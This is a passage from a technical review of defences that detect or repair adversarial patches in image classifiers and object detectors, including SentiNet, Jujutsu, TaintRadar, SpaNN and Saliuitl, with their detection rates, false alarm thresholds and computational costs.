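| FGSM, weak | 0.65 | 3.9% | 15.1% | 27.6% |
| FGSM, strong | 0.95 | 55.1% | 84.4% | 93.4% |
| BIM, weak | 0.37 | 14.7% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| PGD, weak | 0.97 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 75.2% | 87.3% | 94.1% |

PASA has the same AUC on strong FGSM and Carlini-Wagner attacks, but at a false alarm rate of 1% it detects 55% of the strong FGSM attacks and 75% of the Carlini-Wagner attacks. The AUC covers every false alarm rate, including ones like 50% that no defender would accept, so detection can differ at the low rates that matter in practice even when the AUC is the same. If 1 image in 1,000 is an attack and the false alarm rate is 1%, about 7% of PASA's alarms would be correct for Carlini-Wagner attacks, 9% for PGD, and only 0.4% for weak FGSM.

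PASA also depends partly on known attacks. Its thresholds come from clean images alone, but Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise level that detected attacks best, separately for each collection of images. A defender with a new kind of image would therefore need examples of attacks to tune the noise level.

The authors write, without giving figures, that directly applying PASA to patches "does not work" because a patch changes only one part of the image. They suggest adding noise to the network's hidden activations instead, since a patch still changes these a lot, but leave this to future work. PASA also does much worse on faint-noise attacks when the total change is small. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, its AUC fell from 0.98 against strong PGD to 0.59 against a version of PGD that limits the total change rather than the change to each pixel.

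### Choosing a threshold

The defender can set a threshold using only clean images. They collect these from the place where the detector will work, compute a score for each, and sort the scores from most to least suspicious. If the defender tolerates false alarms on 1% of clean images and has 5,000 of them, the threshold goes between the 50th and 51st most suspicious scores. The defender can then check the false alarm rate on a second set of clean images.

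The tolerable false alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If a service receives a million images a day and its staff can check 500 alarms, the rate can be at most 0.05%. If an alarm only starts a second automatic test, 10% may be acceptable.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate requires many clean images. With 1,000 images and a target of 1%, only ten images determine the threshold, and the true rate can easily be anywhere between about 0.4% and 1.6%. With 5,000 images, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. At a rate of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 images would produce one false alarm on average. Even a test with no false alarms in 3,000 images would show only that the true rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence.

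Bhusal and colleagues set PASA's thresholds to give false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on one set of clean images, then measured the rates on another. They warn that the target and measured rates are very unlikely to match exactly. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, PASA's measured rates were closer to the targets than those of the four other detectors.

The clean test images were all ones that the network had classified correctly, so the false alarm rates may be higher in use. This selection excludes about a quarter of clean images, because the ResNet-50 tested labels only 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A defender should include these images when setting the threshold, because the detector will also receive them in use.

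When the masking test uses steps of 0.1%, the smallest mask changes the label of 18% of clean images, so no threshold can bring the false alarm rate below 18%. Smaller steps might lower this limit, but Jha, Jha and colleagues give no detection rates for masks as small as 0.01%, which would be about nine pixels for Inception v3.

A detector with two measures also needs a rule for combining them, and the PASA paper describes two. In one passage, the detector rejects an image that fails either measure, and in another, it accepts an image that passes either one. If each threshold has a false alarm rate of 5%, the first rule has an overall rate between 5% and 10%. The second has a rate of at most 5%, but it would miss more attacks.

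### What does the test cost?

Most of the computing time goes to running the network. The table shows the number of runs for one 299 × 299 pixel image, assuming Integrated Gradients uses 50 steps and the confidence metric uses 1,000 copies. A gradient run takes longer than a plain run because it also goes backwards through the network.

| Test | Gradient runs | Plain runs |
|---|---|---|
| Masking test, up to 0.4% in steps of 0.1% | 50 | up to 5 |
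| Attribution-based confidence | 50 | 1,001 |
| Leave-one-out, one pixel at a time | 0 | 89,402 |
| PASA | 100 | 2 |

Of the four tests, the masking test takes the least computation, but it still takes at least 50 times as much as classifying the image. Many of the runs can happen in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total computation. Setting a threshold for the masking test on 10,000 clean images takes another 500,000 gradient runs, though only once for each network and type of image.

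In measurements by Bhusal and colleagues, PASA took 0.0156 seconds per image on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Their simplified version of ML-LOO took 0.0540 seconds, and a detector that only compares the network's outputs with and without noise took 0.0051. PASA was faster than the simplified ML-LOO even though it computes two Integrated Gradients maps per image and the other method should need only one. Implementation differences may explain this, so the run counts are probably a better guide than these times.

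The confidence metric could save many runs by stopping as soon as a score was clearly above or below the threshold, and use most of its runs on borderline images. SATYA already stops early, using a sequential test. After each sample, it compares how well the results so far fit two hypotheses. In Raj's experiments, these were that fewer than 47% of the variations get a certain label and that more than 53% do. SATYA stops when one hypothesis fits clearly better, or after 2,000 samples. With GoogLeNet, about 80% of attacked images needed fewer than 200 samples.

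Early stopping makes the delay unpredictable, however. With CaffeNet, SATYA finished 91% of attacked images and 70% of clean ones within 4 seconds on an older graphics card, but the slowest attacked image took 22 seconds. That might be fine for checking uploads to a website, but it would be too slow for a moving car.

### When the images change

A threshold keeps its false alarm rate only while new images resemble the ones used to set it. In the experiments by Jha, Raj and colleagues, a threshold of 0.85 would flag 30% of the digit images, but 74% of the letters and 81% of the clothes. Flagging the letters and clothes is right for a confidence metric, since a classifier of digits has no correct label for a shoe. But nobody had attacked these pictures, so a patch detector that flagged them would be raising false alarms.

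Milder changes have a similar effect. When Jha, Raj and colleagues rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees, the confidence scores fell along with the classifier's accuracy. A camera that gets knocked out of position or starts working at night could therefore set off many alarms with no patch in view. On photographs, PASA flags images that react too little to noise, so a change that made clean images more sensitive to noise would reduce false alarms but might also hide attacks.

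A defender can watch for such changes without knowing which images contain patches. As long as attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the overall alarm rate is a good estimate of the false alarm rate. If the overall rate rises from 1% to 3%, either the images have changed or attacks have become much more common, and someone should look at a sample of the flagged images before setting a new threshold. Resetting the threshold automatically would be risky, because a wave of real attacks would then make the detector miss more of them.

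## How do detectors check that the highlighted region is a patch?

A bright region on a heat map can be a patch or the object that the label correctly names. The masking test does not reliably distinguish the two, because blacking out part of either a patch or a small bird can change the label. Later detectors therefore run a second test on the region itself. SentiNet and Jujutsu paste the region onto other photographs and check whether it determines their labels too. TaintRadar removes the region and measures how far the original label falls in the network's ranking.

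### Removing the region without a second test

An early defence in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) computes a heat map with Guided Backpropagation, keeps the pixels above a threshold and closes small gaps between them. It then ignores regions below a minimum area and blacks out the others. It has no second test to check that these regions are patches, and relies on influential pixels being densest on a patch.

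On the network VGG-19, this method defeated 98.0% of successful targeted LaVAN attacks when the noise covered 2% of the image, 67.2% at 10% and 15.3% at 25%. Hayes also tried a version that receives the patch's location and fills that area from the surrounding pixels. It defeated 68.5% of the attacks at 25%, so enough of the object was usually left to recognise. The first version must have failed mostly because it found the wrong pixels or because the blacked-out area itself made the network misclassify the image.

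Untargeted LaVAN attacks were harder to remove, with a success rate of 63.0% at 2%. Hayes suggests that they leave a weaker signal on the heat map because they stop at the first wrong label.

The defence treats every image as if it might contain a patch, which lowered VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from 74.2% to 65.4%. Hayes reports that the defence makes the network misclassify 12% of clean images, which matches the share of previously correct labels that the network lost.

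One way to reduce this damage is to require two signs of a patch in the same place. Local gradients smoothing, another early defence, dims areas where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel, but fur and foliage have sharp changes too. *Enhanced Local Gradient Smoothing* (Cheng and Wang, 2022) combines it with a saliency map, so that it mainly dims sharp textures that also affect the label. Cheng and Wang report higher accuracy than with smoothing alone, both on LaVAN noise covering about 1% to 2.2% of the image and on a 5% patch of Brown and colleagues' type. All their patches were near the top right corner, away from the main object, which makes the task easier.

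### SentiNet: pasting the region onto other photographs

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) relies on the fact that a universal patch works on almost any photograph. A dog's face is good evidence for "dog" in its own picture, but adding it to a picture of a teapot shouldn't change the classifier's label to "dog".

SentiNet starts with a Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and keeps everything above 15% of the map's highest value. This region may include part of the real object as well as the patch. To separate them, SentiNet cuts the image into segments, classifies each one, and takes the two labels with the highest confidence other than the predicted one. It computes a Grad-CAM map for each of these labels and subtracts it from the original map, which gives additional, narrower candidate regions.

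SentiNet pastes each candidate region onto 100 clean photographs and counts how many the network gives the suspicious label. A large region could raise this count just by hiding the objects underneath, so SentiNet also pastes an inert pattern of the same shape, usually random noise, onto the same photographs and records the network's average confidence. If confidence stays high with the inert pattern, the region isn't hiding much, and its contents must have caused any switches to the suspicious label.

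As a hypothetical example of how the two measurements work together, suppose the correct label's raw score is 6 for ten of the 100 photographs, 12 for sixty, 16 for twenty-five and 22 for five. The suspicious label's raw score starts at 0 for all of them.

SentiNet pastes the highlighted region onto 100 photographs. A dog's face cut from a clean photograph adds 8 points to the score for "sheepdog" in each one, which exceeds the original class's score only in the ten photographs where that score is 6. A toaster patch adds 20 points for "toaster" and exceeds the original class's score in 95 photographs. Both regions are small, so pasting noise instead of either one leaves the network's confidence at 0.9.

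A close-up in which the dog's face fills most of the frame still adds only 8 points, but it covers most of each teapot or bicycle and cuts the correct labels' scores to a third. The highest of those scores is now 7.3, so the network labels all 100 photographs "sheepdog". But noise of the same shape also hides the objects, and the network's confidence drops to 0.2.

| Pasted region | Photographs taken over | Confidence with noise instead | Result |
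|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's face | 10% | 0.9 | Clean |
| Close-up of a dog's face | 100% | 0.2 | Clean |
| Universal patch | 95% | 0.9 | Attack |
| Patch made for one image | 0% | 0.9 | Clean, wrongly |

The patch in the last row adds 20 points in its own photograph but only 3 elsewhere, because its effect depends on its surroundings. That isn't enough to outscore even the weakest of the other labels, so the test doesn't flag it. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that patches made for specific images may be a problem for SentiNet.

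SentiNet decides which combinations are suspicious by measuring both quantities for clean images, plotting them against each other, and fitting a curve along the upper edge of the points. It flags an image whose point lies too far beyond the curve. This requires clean images but no examples of attacks.

Chou and colleagues put a toaster patch covering about 25% of the image at random positions on 400 ImageNet photographs. The patch fooled the network VGG-16 on 338 of them. SentiNet flagged 333 of these (98.5%), along with 4.8% of clean images. The masking test detected a toaster patch of about the same size at a similar rate, but flagged 33% of clean images. The networks and photographs differ, but the gap in false positives is large enough that the second test probably explains most of it.

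SentiNet was also tested on videos of a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. It flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch and 9.8% of those without. A majority vote over ten frames at a time removed the errors in both videos. All the frames show the same banana, though, so the false alarm rate may be quite different for other scenes.

SentiNet has trouble with very large patches because, like the close-up, they cover much of the photographs it pastes them onto. Chou and colleagues made patches with a relative size above 0.35 partly transparent. These patches fell below the alarm threshold but still fooled the network about 90% of the time.

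### Jujutsu: a smaller test, followed by a repair

*Jujutsu* uses a similar transplant test with two photographs instead of 100. It computes a saliency map by averaging the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, smooths the map, and draws a box around the highest point. In the main tests, the box covers about 20% of the image, while the patches cover 5% to 7%.

The detector then pastes the contents of the box into two clean photographs. It chooses the spot where the saliency map is lowest, which is unlikely to cover the main object. If both photographs get the same label as the suspicious image, it raises a provisional alarm.

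Careful placement partly serves the same purpose as SentiNet's inert pattern, because a region that covers nothing important can't change the prediction by hiding something the classifier needs. In one comparison, careful placement gave a false alarm rate of 1.55%, compared with 2.9% for random placement, but its detection rate was slightly lower, at 98.35% compared with 99.07%.

After a provisional alarm, Jujutsu blanks some or all of the box and uses a generative network to fill it with plausible content. The classifier then labels the repaired picture, and that label becomes the final answer. If it is the same as before the repair, Jujutsu cancels the alarm, because removing a real patch should have changed the label.

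For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the transplant alone caught 93.4% of attacks with 5% patches and 99.7% with 7% patches, and flagged about 4% of clean images. When the repair step replaced the whole box, it reduced false alarms to 1.74% with almost no loss in detection, which averaged 96.89% over the three patch sizes. On six other networks, the detection rate ranged from 97.8% to 99.9% and the false alarm rate from 0.7% to 3.5%.

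The network correctly labeled 77.47% of the repaired attack images. When the box was blacked out but not filled, it correctly labeled 75.24%, so filling the box with the generative network added only about two points. Filling the box helped far more on celebrity faces, raising the rate from 48.12% to 64.56%. A black box over a face probably removes much of what identifies the person, and plausible content can restore only some of it.

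Two photographs may seem few for a transplant test. The table shows what happened with one, two and three on ImageNet.

| Photographs used | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.79% | 4.78% |
| 2 | 97.58% | 1.76% |
| 3 | 96.40% | 0.82% |

About 37% of false alarms remained after a second photograph, and almost half of those remained after a third. If false alarms were independent, the second photograph would have reduced them from 4.78% to about 0.2%. So some clean images cause false alarms whichever photograph the contents of the box are pasted into. In these images, the box probably contains a whole object, such as a small bird. Pasting a complete bird into an empty corner of another photograph makes a picture with two objects, and the network may reasonably name the bird.

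Results on other kinds of images support this. Before any repair, Jujutsu raised false alarms on none of the celebrity faces and on fewer than 0.6% of the photographs of places. In these images, the box usually contains only part of the face or scene. On Imagenette's photographs of objects, the false alarm rate was 8% to 9%.

A larger box is more likely to contain the patch, but it can also contain more of an ordinary object and leaves a larger hole to repair. With a box covering about 12% of the image, the detector caught 91.93% of attacks, and 0.08% of clean images set off the final alarm. With a box covering about 30%, it caught 99.07% of attacks, but the false alarm rate rose to 7.82%.

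Untargeted attacks are a bigger problem for the method. These patches may push different photographs to different wrong labels, so there is no fixed label to check for after the transplant. When the researchers skipped the transplant and repaired every image, they recovered the correct label in 55.15% of attacks and wrongly treated 44% of clean images as attacked. The box located the patch in over 68% of the attacked images, so failing to find the region was only part of the difficulty. Without the transplant, Jujutsu also could not reliably tell which images needed repair.

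*Jujutsu* also compares its method with SentiNet, which caught only 73.04% of patches covering 5% to 7% of the image and flagged 7.66% of clean images. The paper explains the low detection rate by noting that subtracting the maps of other labels can remove the patch itself if it also shows up on those maps. Chou and colleagues' rate of 98.5% may also be higher because their patch covered 25% of the image and they used a different network.

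### TaintRadar: removing the region and watching the ranking

The transplant test only detects a patch that still works after it is moved, and some physical attacks work without meeting that condition. For example, an attacker can print a pair of glasses that makes a face recognition system misidentify one particular wearer, and the glasses don't have to work on anyone else.

*Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced TaintRadar to catch both kinds of attack. TaintRadar removes a suspicious region from the original image and checks how far the predicted label drops in the ranking of all labels. On a patched picture of a banana, "toaster" may drop from first place to fortieth. On a clean picture of a sheepdog, removing a small region might put "collie" first and "sheepdog" second. The masking test would flag both pictures, because both labels changed.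 For ImageNet, TaintRadar is set to flag only drops of more than two places, so the sheepdog picture passes.

Choosing what to remove is difficult because blanking the whole region that supports the label can also push a correct label far down, especially when the region contains most of the object. Li and colleagues narrow down what to remove by looking at which labels the region suppresses. A successful patch has to suppress the original label and many others from one small area. An ordinary object also suppresses competing labels, but different parts suppress different labels. For instance, a dog's ears may suppress "cat" while its legs suppress "seal".

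TaintRadar works in four steps:

1. It uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to find the region that supports the predicted label, much as Grad-CAM does.
2. It fills that region with noise and notes the K labels whose scores rise most.
3. For each of these labels, it finds the part of the original image that was suppressing it, and keeps only the area that all K parts share.
4. It fills this shared area with noise and measures how far the original label falls in the ranking.

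On a clean image, the K parts should overlap little, so the last step removes almost nothing. On a patched image, they should all include much of the patch. Suppose each part covers 100 cells of a map. If all the parts share 60 cells of a patch, the last step removes those 60. If the parts of a dog share only 3 cells, it removes those 3, and the label will probably stay near the top.

Li and colleagues chose the settings using only clean images. For ImageNet, they aimed for a 6% false alarm rate and chose K = 9 with a threshold of two places. The measured rate on 400 other clean images was 6.25%.

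They also trained patches on batches of 1, 4 or 16 images to vary how universal the patches were. They compared TaintRadar with their own version of SentiNet, which seems to be a fair reimplementation because it had reached a 98.11% detection rate on the original SentiNet task. The table gives detection rates for patches in the bottom right corner. Patch sizes are relative to the image, probably to its width.

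| Patch size | SentiNet, 1 training image | SentiNet, 16 images | TaintRadar, 1 training image | TaintRadar, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.3% | 87.9% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 0.3 | 81.3% | 100% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| 0.4 | 57.3% | 99.8% | 91.5% | 97.3% |

SentiNet does much worse on patches trained on a single image, as the transplant argument predicts, while TaintRadar changes little. SentiNet's rates also peak at the middle size. According to Li and colleagues, the smallest patches take over fewer of the clean photographs, and the largest hide too much of them, which lowers the network's confidence when noise takes the patch's place. (They tested random positions too, but most of the SentiNet figures there are identical for two different kinds of patch, which looks like a copying error.)

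SentiNet still caught between half and four fifths of the patches trained on one image. Li and colleagues made these patches with Brown and colleagues' method, which normally varies a patch's position and angle during training, so some may have happened to work on other images too. LaVAN noise made for one image and one position would probably be harder for a transplant test to detect, unless SentiNet's cut-out included enough of the surrounding photograph.

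The difference is clearest with the glasses. Of 978 successful attacks on the face recognition network VGG-Face, TaintRadar flagged 73.42%, with a false alarm rate of 5.5%. SentiNet flagged 0.72% of the attacks and 2% of clean faces, so it was less likely to flag an attack than an ordinary face.

TaintRadar's lower rate on faces has two likely causes. The region it removes from clean faces is fairly large, so Li and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 13 places to keep false alarms down. The glasses also cover an area around the eyes that the network relies on to recognise people, which makes the attack look more like ordinary evidence.

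In videos of three of the researchers wearing printed glasses, TaintRadar flagged 79.78% of the frames in which the attack succeeded. In videos of a banana next to a printed toaster patch, it flagged 88.63% of such frames and one of 600 clean frames (0.17%). The clean frames came from only five videos of a banana, so the 6.25% false alarm rate on varied photographs is a better guide to ordinary use.

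The ranking test can miss patches too. If a patch makes the network mistake one breed of dog for a similar one, removing it may only drop the wrong breed to second place. TaintRadar also needs the attack to occupy a compact area at the scale of the network's last layer. Li and colleagues note that several small stickers spread over a traffic sign don't meet this condition if the system shrinks the sign to 32 × 32 pixels.

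### Repair guided by attribution or concepts

Other researchers have followed Hayes's approach more closely and tried to improve the map or the repair. *Adversarial Pixel and Patch Detection Using Attribution Analysis* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2023) applies attribution to attacks on individual pixels as well as to patches. Sumit Kumar Jha, who worked on the 2019 masking study, is a co-author.

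*Attribution guided purification against adversarial patch* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines masking with purification, which tries to turn an attacked image back into an ordinary one. Its keywords include diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps and so could plausibly fill in what a mask removes. Yin and colleagues say that guiding the repair with attribution damages the image less than other heuristic defences do and reduces the strangeness that masks introduce. Jujutsu's generative network addresses the same problem.

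Concept-based masking (Mehrotra et al., 2025) also has no second test, because it blurs part of every image and accepts the new label. Using ResNet-50 on Imagenette, Mehrotra and colleagues compared it with PatchCleanser, which masks image regions without using attribution.

| Defence | Clean images | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 96.9% | 92.2% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
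| Concept-based masking | 97.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% |

The clean column gives the share of images that keep their original label, and the other columns give the share of successful attacks for which the defense restores the correct label. Concept-based masking does better in every column, and it doesn't require knowing the patch's size. But Mehrotra and colleagues reduced PatchCleanser's number of masks from six to three for this comparison, so these may not be PatchCleanser's best results. PatchCleanser also certifies some of its labels, which concept-based masking doesn't do.

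Blurring more concepts doesn't always help. When the defence blurred 10% of the pixels on each concept's map, using one concept kept 97.0% of clean labels and recovered 92.0% of images with 1% patches, while using five kept 91.2% and recovered 93.2%. Two or three concepts gave the best balance, recovering about 95% of these images. Apparently, a patch can activate more than one important concept, but as the defence moves on to less important concepts, it increasingly blurs evidence for the correct label.

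The method also needs a set of reference images for each label, from which it extracts the concepts. This is easy for Imagenette's ten classes but takes much more preparation for ImageNet's 1,000. Like the other defences, the method depends on the attacker not manipulating the map. Mehrotra and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on the concepts to future work.

### What each method assumes and costs

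The table compares what each defence needs from the patch and how many extra times it runs the network. The counts follow from the published procedures and leave out preparation and the original classification.

| Defence | Assumption about the patch | Extra runs per image | Flags or repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes | Forms a dense cluster on the heat map | 1 gradient run, 1 plain run | Repairs by blacking out |
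| SentiNet | Works on most images and is not too large | 3 Grad-CAM maps, 200 plain runs per candidate region, 1 per segment | Flags |
| Jujutsu | Forces one label on most images and fits in the box | About 15 gradient runs, 2 plain runs, then a repair after an alarm | Both |
| TaintRadar | Suppresses many labels from one compact area | About 10 gradient runs, 2 plain runs | Flags |
| Concept-based masking | Activates the label's top concepts | About 1 plain run | Repairs by blurring |

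The running times are consistent with these counts. Li and colleagues measured 79 milliseconds per image for TaintRadar and 7.73 seconds for SentiNet on the same computer. Chou and colleagues estimate about 2.5 seconds for SentiNet, most of it for cutting the image into segments. Jujutsu's detection step took 346 milliseconds on a newer graphics card, nearly all of it for computing the saliency map. The Jujutsu paper estimates that a faster kind of map would reduce this to about 6 milliseconds, but didn't test how well the detector would work with one.

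Even with the best of these false alarm rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 1 in every 1,000 images had a patch, about 5% of Jujutsu's alarms on ImageNet would be real, compared with 2% for SentiNet and 1.5% for TaintRadar. All three are much better than the masking test, at 0.3%, but a person checking Jujutsu's alarms would still see about 18 clean images for each attack.

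A defender could reduce false alarms further by requiring both TaintRadar and a transplant test to flag an image. This would work well against universal patches, but it would miss the adversarial glasses, which the transplant test almost never flags. Raising an alarm when either test flags the image would keep the glasses detectable, but the false alarm rate would be at least TaintRadar's 6%.

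## Does the signal hold for several patches, object detectors and transformers?

An attacker can spread an attack over several small patches, which weakens any detector that looks for one suspicious region. Suppose the correct label has a raw score of 10, "toaster" has 0, and a single patch adds 16 points to "toaster". Covering the patch restores the correct label, so the detector raises an alarm. Four patches that add 5 points each bring "toaster" to 20. Covering any one of them leaves 15, so the label stays the same wherever the detector puts its cover. This works only if the score for "toaster" stays above 10 when one patch is covered. If each patch added only 3 points, the attack would still succeed with 12, but covering one patch would lower the score to 9 and restore the correct label.

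Transplant tests such as SentiNet and Jujutsu have a similar problem, because the region they paste onto other photographs may contain only a quarter of the attack. The masking test should be less affected, since it blacks out the highest-scoring pixels wherever they are, but Jha, Jha and colleagues tested it only on images with one patch.

### Why a fixed threshold needs retuning

Many detectors also depend on a saliency threshold, above which an activation or some other measure counts as suspicious. Themis, a defence that *SpaNN* uses for comparison, takes the activations of a network's first convolutional layer and marks a position as important if its activation is at least a fixed fraction of the highest value on the map. It then looks for a square window with many important positions and raises an alarm if covering that window changes the network's output.

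The table gives invented counts of important positions on a map of 100 positions, for three choices of the fraction.

| Image | At least 20% of the maximum | At least 50% | At least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70 | 35 | 8 |
| One patch | 40 | 10 | 9 |
| Four patches | 58 | 36 | 35 |

At 80%, the image with one patch has a count similar to the clean image's, and at 50%, the image with four patches does. Only the first column separates both attacks from the clean image by a wide margin, and an attacker who knew that a detector used 20% could aim for a count near 70. Whole rows distinguish the images better than any single column. Patches raise the maximum, so ordinary positions fall below the threshold early and the count then stays level, while the clean image's count keeps falling.

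The best cut-off also changes with the network and the images. *SpaNN* plots such counts for INRIA, a collection of photographs of people, and for the small pictures of CIFAR-10. The curve for clean INRIA images is closer to the curves for attacked images from both collections than to the curve for clean CIFAR-10 images, so a cut-off tuned on CIFAR-10 could flag many clean INRIA photographs. Much of this difference seems to come from the network, because INRIA and another collection, Pascal VOC, have similar curves when the same network processes both.

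### SpaNN step by step

SpaNN replaces the single cut-off with a whole series and trains a small network to recognise the resulting curves. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the activations of the first convolutional layer and adds them up over all channels, which gives one number per position.
2. It makes 20 black-and-white maps from these numbers. The first marks every position, the second those with at least 5% of the maximum, and so on up to 95%.
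3. On each map, it groups marked positions that touch, using a clustering method called DBSCAN that discards isolated points. It records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in a cluster, and how much that average varies between clusters.
4. It feeds the resulting 80 numbers, as four curves of 20 points, to a small network that returns a score between 0 and 1.

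None of these steps requires a particular number of patches. The researchers trained the small network only on images with one patch, then tested it on images with up to four. For ImageNet, they used 2% of the 50,000 validation images for training and optimised a separate patch for every image. For object detection, they trained on one published patch design and tested on another.

The next table gives detection accuracy on ImageNet for equal numbers of successful attacks and clean images, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50%. Jedi looks for areas with unusually irregular pixel values, and NAPGuard is a network trained to recognise patches as if they were objects.

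| Patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.66% | 97.66% | 89.07% | 69.82% |
| 2 | 96.64% | 63.90% | 82.98% | 75.84% |
| 4 | 97.33% | 57.79% | 80.01% | 88.70% |

Themis is slightly better than SpaNN with one patch but not much better than guessing with four, as expected, since it covers one window at a time. On INRIA, however, Themis improves from 87.88% with one patch per person to 92.62% with two. Perhaps these attacks needed both patches to hide the person, so covering either one was enough to stop them. The samples are also small, with 66 successful attacks using one patch and 62 using two.

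*SpaNN* reports an accuracy of at least 86.13% for object detection and 96.64% for classification on successful attacks, whatever the number of patches. Including failed attacks lowers these minimums only slightly, to 84.78% and 96.35%. This is an advantage over Themis and Jedi, which raise an alarm only when their repair changes the output. On failed ImageNet attacks with one patch, Jedi scores 49.81%, no better than chance.

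SpaNN's accuracy of 96.66% is still modest for a detector that would run mostly on clean images. If it made errors equally often on clean and attacked images, it would flag 3.3% of clean images. If 1 image in 1,000 contained a patch, only about 3% of its alarms would then be real.

SpaNN also needs attack examples and retraining for each combination of network and images, which its developers call its main limitation. They tried a version that learns from clean images and random numbers instead. On ImageNet with one patch, accuracy fell only from 96.62% to 93.78%, counting successful and failed attacks together. On Pascal VOC, it fell from 95.67% to 84.17%, and to 71.74% with a patch design that is harder to detect.

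### SpaNN against an attacker who knows it

The researchers also optimised patches to evade SpaNN, using one patch per person on INRIA. The attacker minimises

(1 − γ) × L(p) + γ × D(p)

where L is low when patch p hides people successfully, D is SpaNN's average score for images with the patch, and γ sets how much the attacker cares about evading detection. The researchers tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and trained five patches for each. As γ rose, SpaNN detected fewer patches, but the patches also hid fewer people. According to *SpaNN*, the attack lost effectiveness faster than the detector lost its detection rate.

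This is encouraging, but the two rates don't show how often a patch hides a person and also escapes detection. Suppose a patch succeeds on 20% of images and SpaNN flags 70% of all patched images. The successful attacks could all be among the flagged images or all among the 30% that SpaNN misses. The test also leaves out classification and attacks with several patches. SpaNN is hard to attack using gradients because a small change to a pixel usually leaves a black-and-white map unchanged. An attacker who replaced the cut-offs and clustering with smooth approximations might do better.

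The patches also evaded several of the other defences, although the attacker had not optimised against them. Because these defences detect different things, such as entropy and dense activations, this may mean that a patch that avoids one kind of irregularity tends to avoid the others.

### Saliuitl: detection followed by repair

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, who developed SpaNN, extended it in *Saliuitl* (2025) into a defence that recovers the original output. It uses the same four kinds of curve to decide whether an image contains patches. If the score is too low, it leaves the image alone. Otherwise, it starts with the highest cut-off, where only the strongest activations remain, and fills in the corresponding pixels from their surroundings. If the label hasn't changed, it lowers the cut-off and fills in a larger area. For classification, it stops at the first new label or when it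 would have to fill in at least half of the image.

This resembles the masking test, but it uses activations to choose which pixels to remove and takes the first new label as the answer. For ImageNet, the table gives the share of successful attacks for which the defence recovered the right label and the share of clean images for which it lost the right label. NutNet, one of the defences in the comparison, greys out areas that a network trained on ordinary images can't reproduce well.

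| Attack | Saliuitl | Themis | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 88.7% / 0.7% | 92.9% / 0.4% | 90.9% / 6.8% |
| Two patches | 85.4% / 0.6% | 17.9% / 0.5% | 90.9% / 9.2% |
| Four patches | 84.4% / 0.9% | 9.5% / 0.7% | 90.4% / 9.0% |
| Triangular patch | 50.7% / 6.1% | 44.2% / 5.0% | 50.2% / 26.3% |

NutNet recovers more labels than Saliuitl with square patches but damages about ten times as many clean images. Saliuitl's advantage comes largely from leaving most clean images untouched. It is weaker against triangular patches, where it recovers only half of the labels. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suggest that the square windows of convolutional networks make other shapes harder to locate. They report every method, including their own, at its best setting for each attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to choose one setting for all of them and would probably do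 somewhat worse.

For object detection with one patch, Saliuitl recovered the original output for 59.1% of successful attacks on INRIA and 54.0% on Pascal VOC. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence that covers large parts of the image in turn, recovered 65.2% and 64.8%, but it also reported many duplicate or non-existent objects.

### Activations are not attribution

SpaNN and Saliuitl look for strong activations in an early layer, but these don't show whether the activations affect the network's output. Suppose a photograph contains a boldly patterned rug and a patch, and both produce activations of 10. An activation map would show them as equally bright. If the rug's activations have no effect on the output and the patch's have a large one, attribution would give the rug a score of zero and the patch a high score.

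In exchange, the defender saves a lot of computation, because an ordinary run of the network produces the early activations without gradients. The defender also doesn't have to choose a label to explain, which is why SpaNN can detect failed attacks and work with object detectors.

The argument that a small patch must produce large activations applies mainly to the last layers, where the patch has to outweigh the rest of the image. After the first group of layers that Yu, Chen and colleagues measured, the activations at the centre of a patch were hardly above the clean average. In the first layer, a patch probably stands out because its texture is unusually busy. Attackers usually make patches with busy textures, but the attack doesn't require them, so a smoother patch might be harder for these methods to find.

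A test of an older defence supports this concern. Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, added a penalty for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels when they optimised patches against object detectors. Local gradients smoothing, which detects such changes, did worse against the smooth patches. On INRIA, the object detector it protected had a mean average precision of 73.3 out of 100 with ordinary patches and 58.5 with smooth ones. (This score counts both missed objects and false ones.) Without any defence, though, the smooth patches took more optimisation steps to do comparable damage.

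### When the patch hides an object

An object detector returns a list of boxes. Networks such as YOLO give each candidate box an objectness score, for whether it contains any object, and a score for each class, then discard boxes with low scores. If a patch makes the network report a false object, the false box has a score that attribution can explain, as in classification. But many attackers want to make a box disappear, such as someone who wears a patch to avoid a surveillance camera. If the patch works, the output contains no "person" score to explain.

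A defender could search the candidates that the network discarded, but there are usually thousands, and nearly all contain only background. Even with the right candidate, the masking test would fail. Suppose the person's shape adds 8 points to the box's objectness and the patch subtracts 7, leaving 1, which is too low to keep the box. The masking test ignores negative attributions, such as the patch's −7, so it would black out the person and leave the patch in place.

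Chiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around class-based saliency maps by lowering objectness instead of changing the class. Removing a region and running the detector again still works if the defender looks for new objects rather than a changed label, as Saliuitl and ObjectSeeker do.

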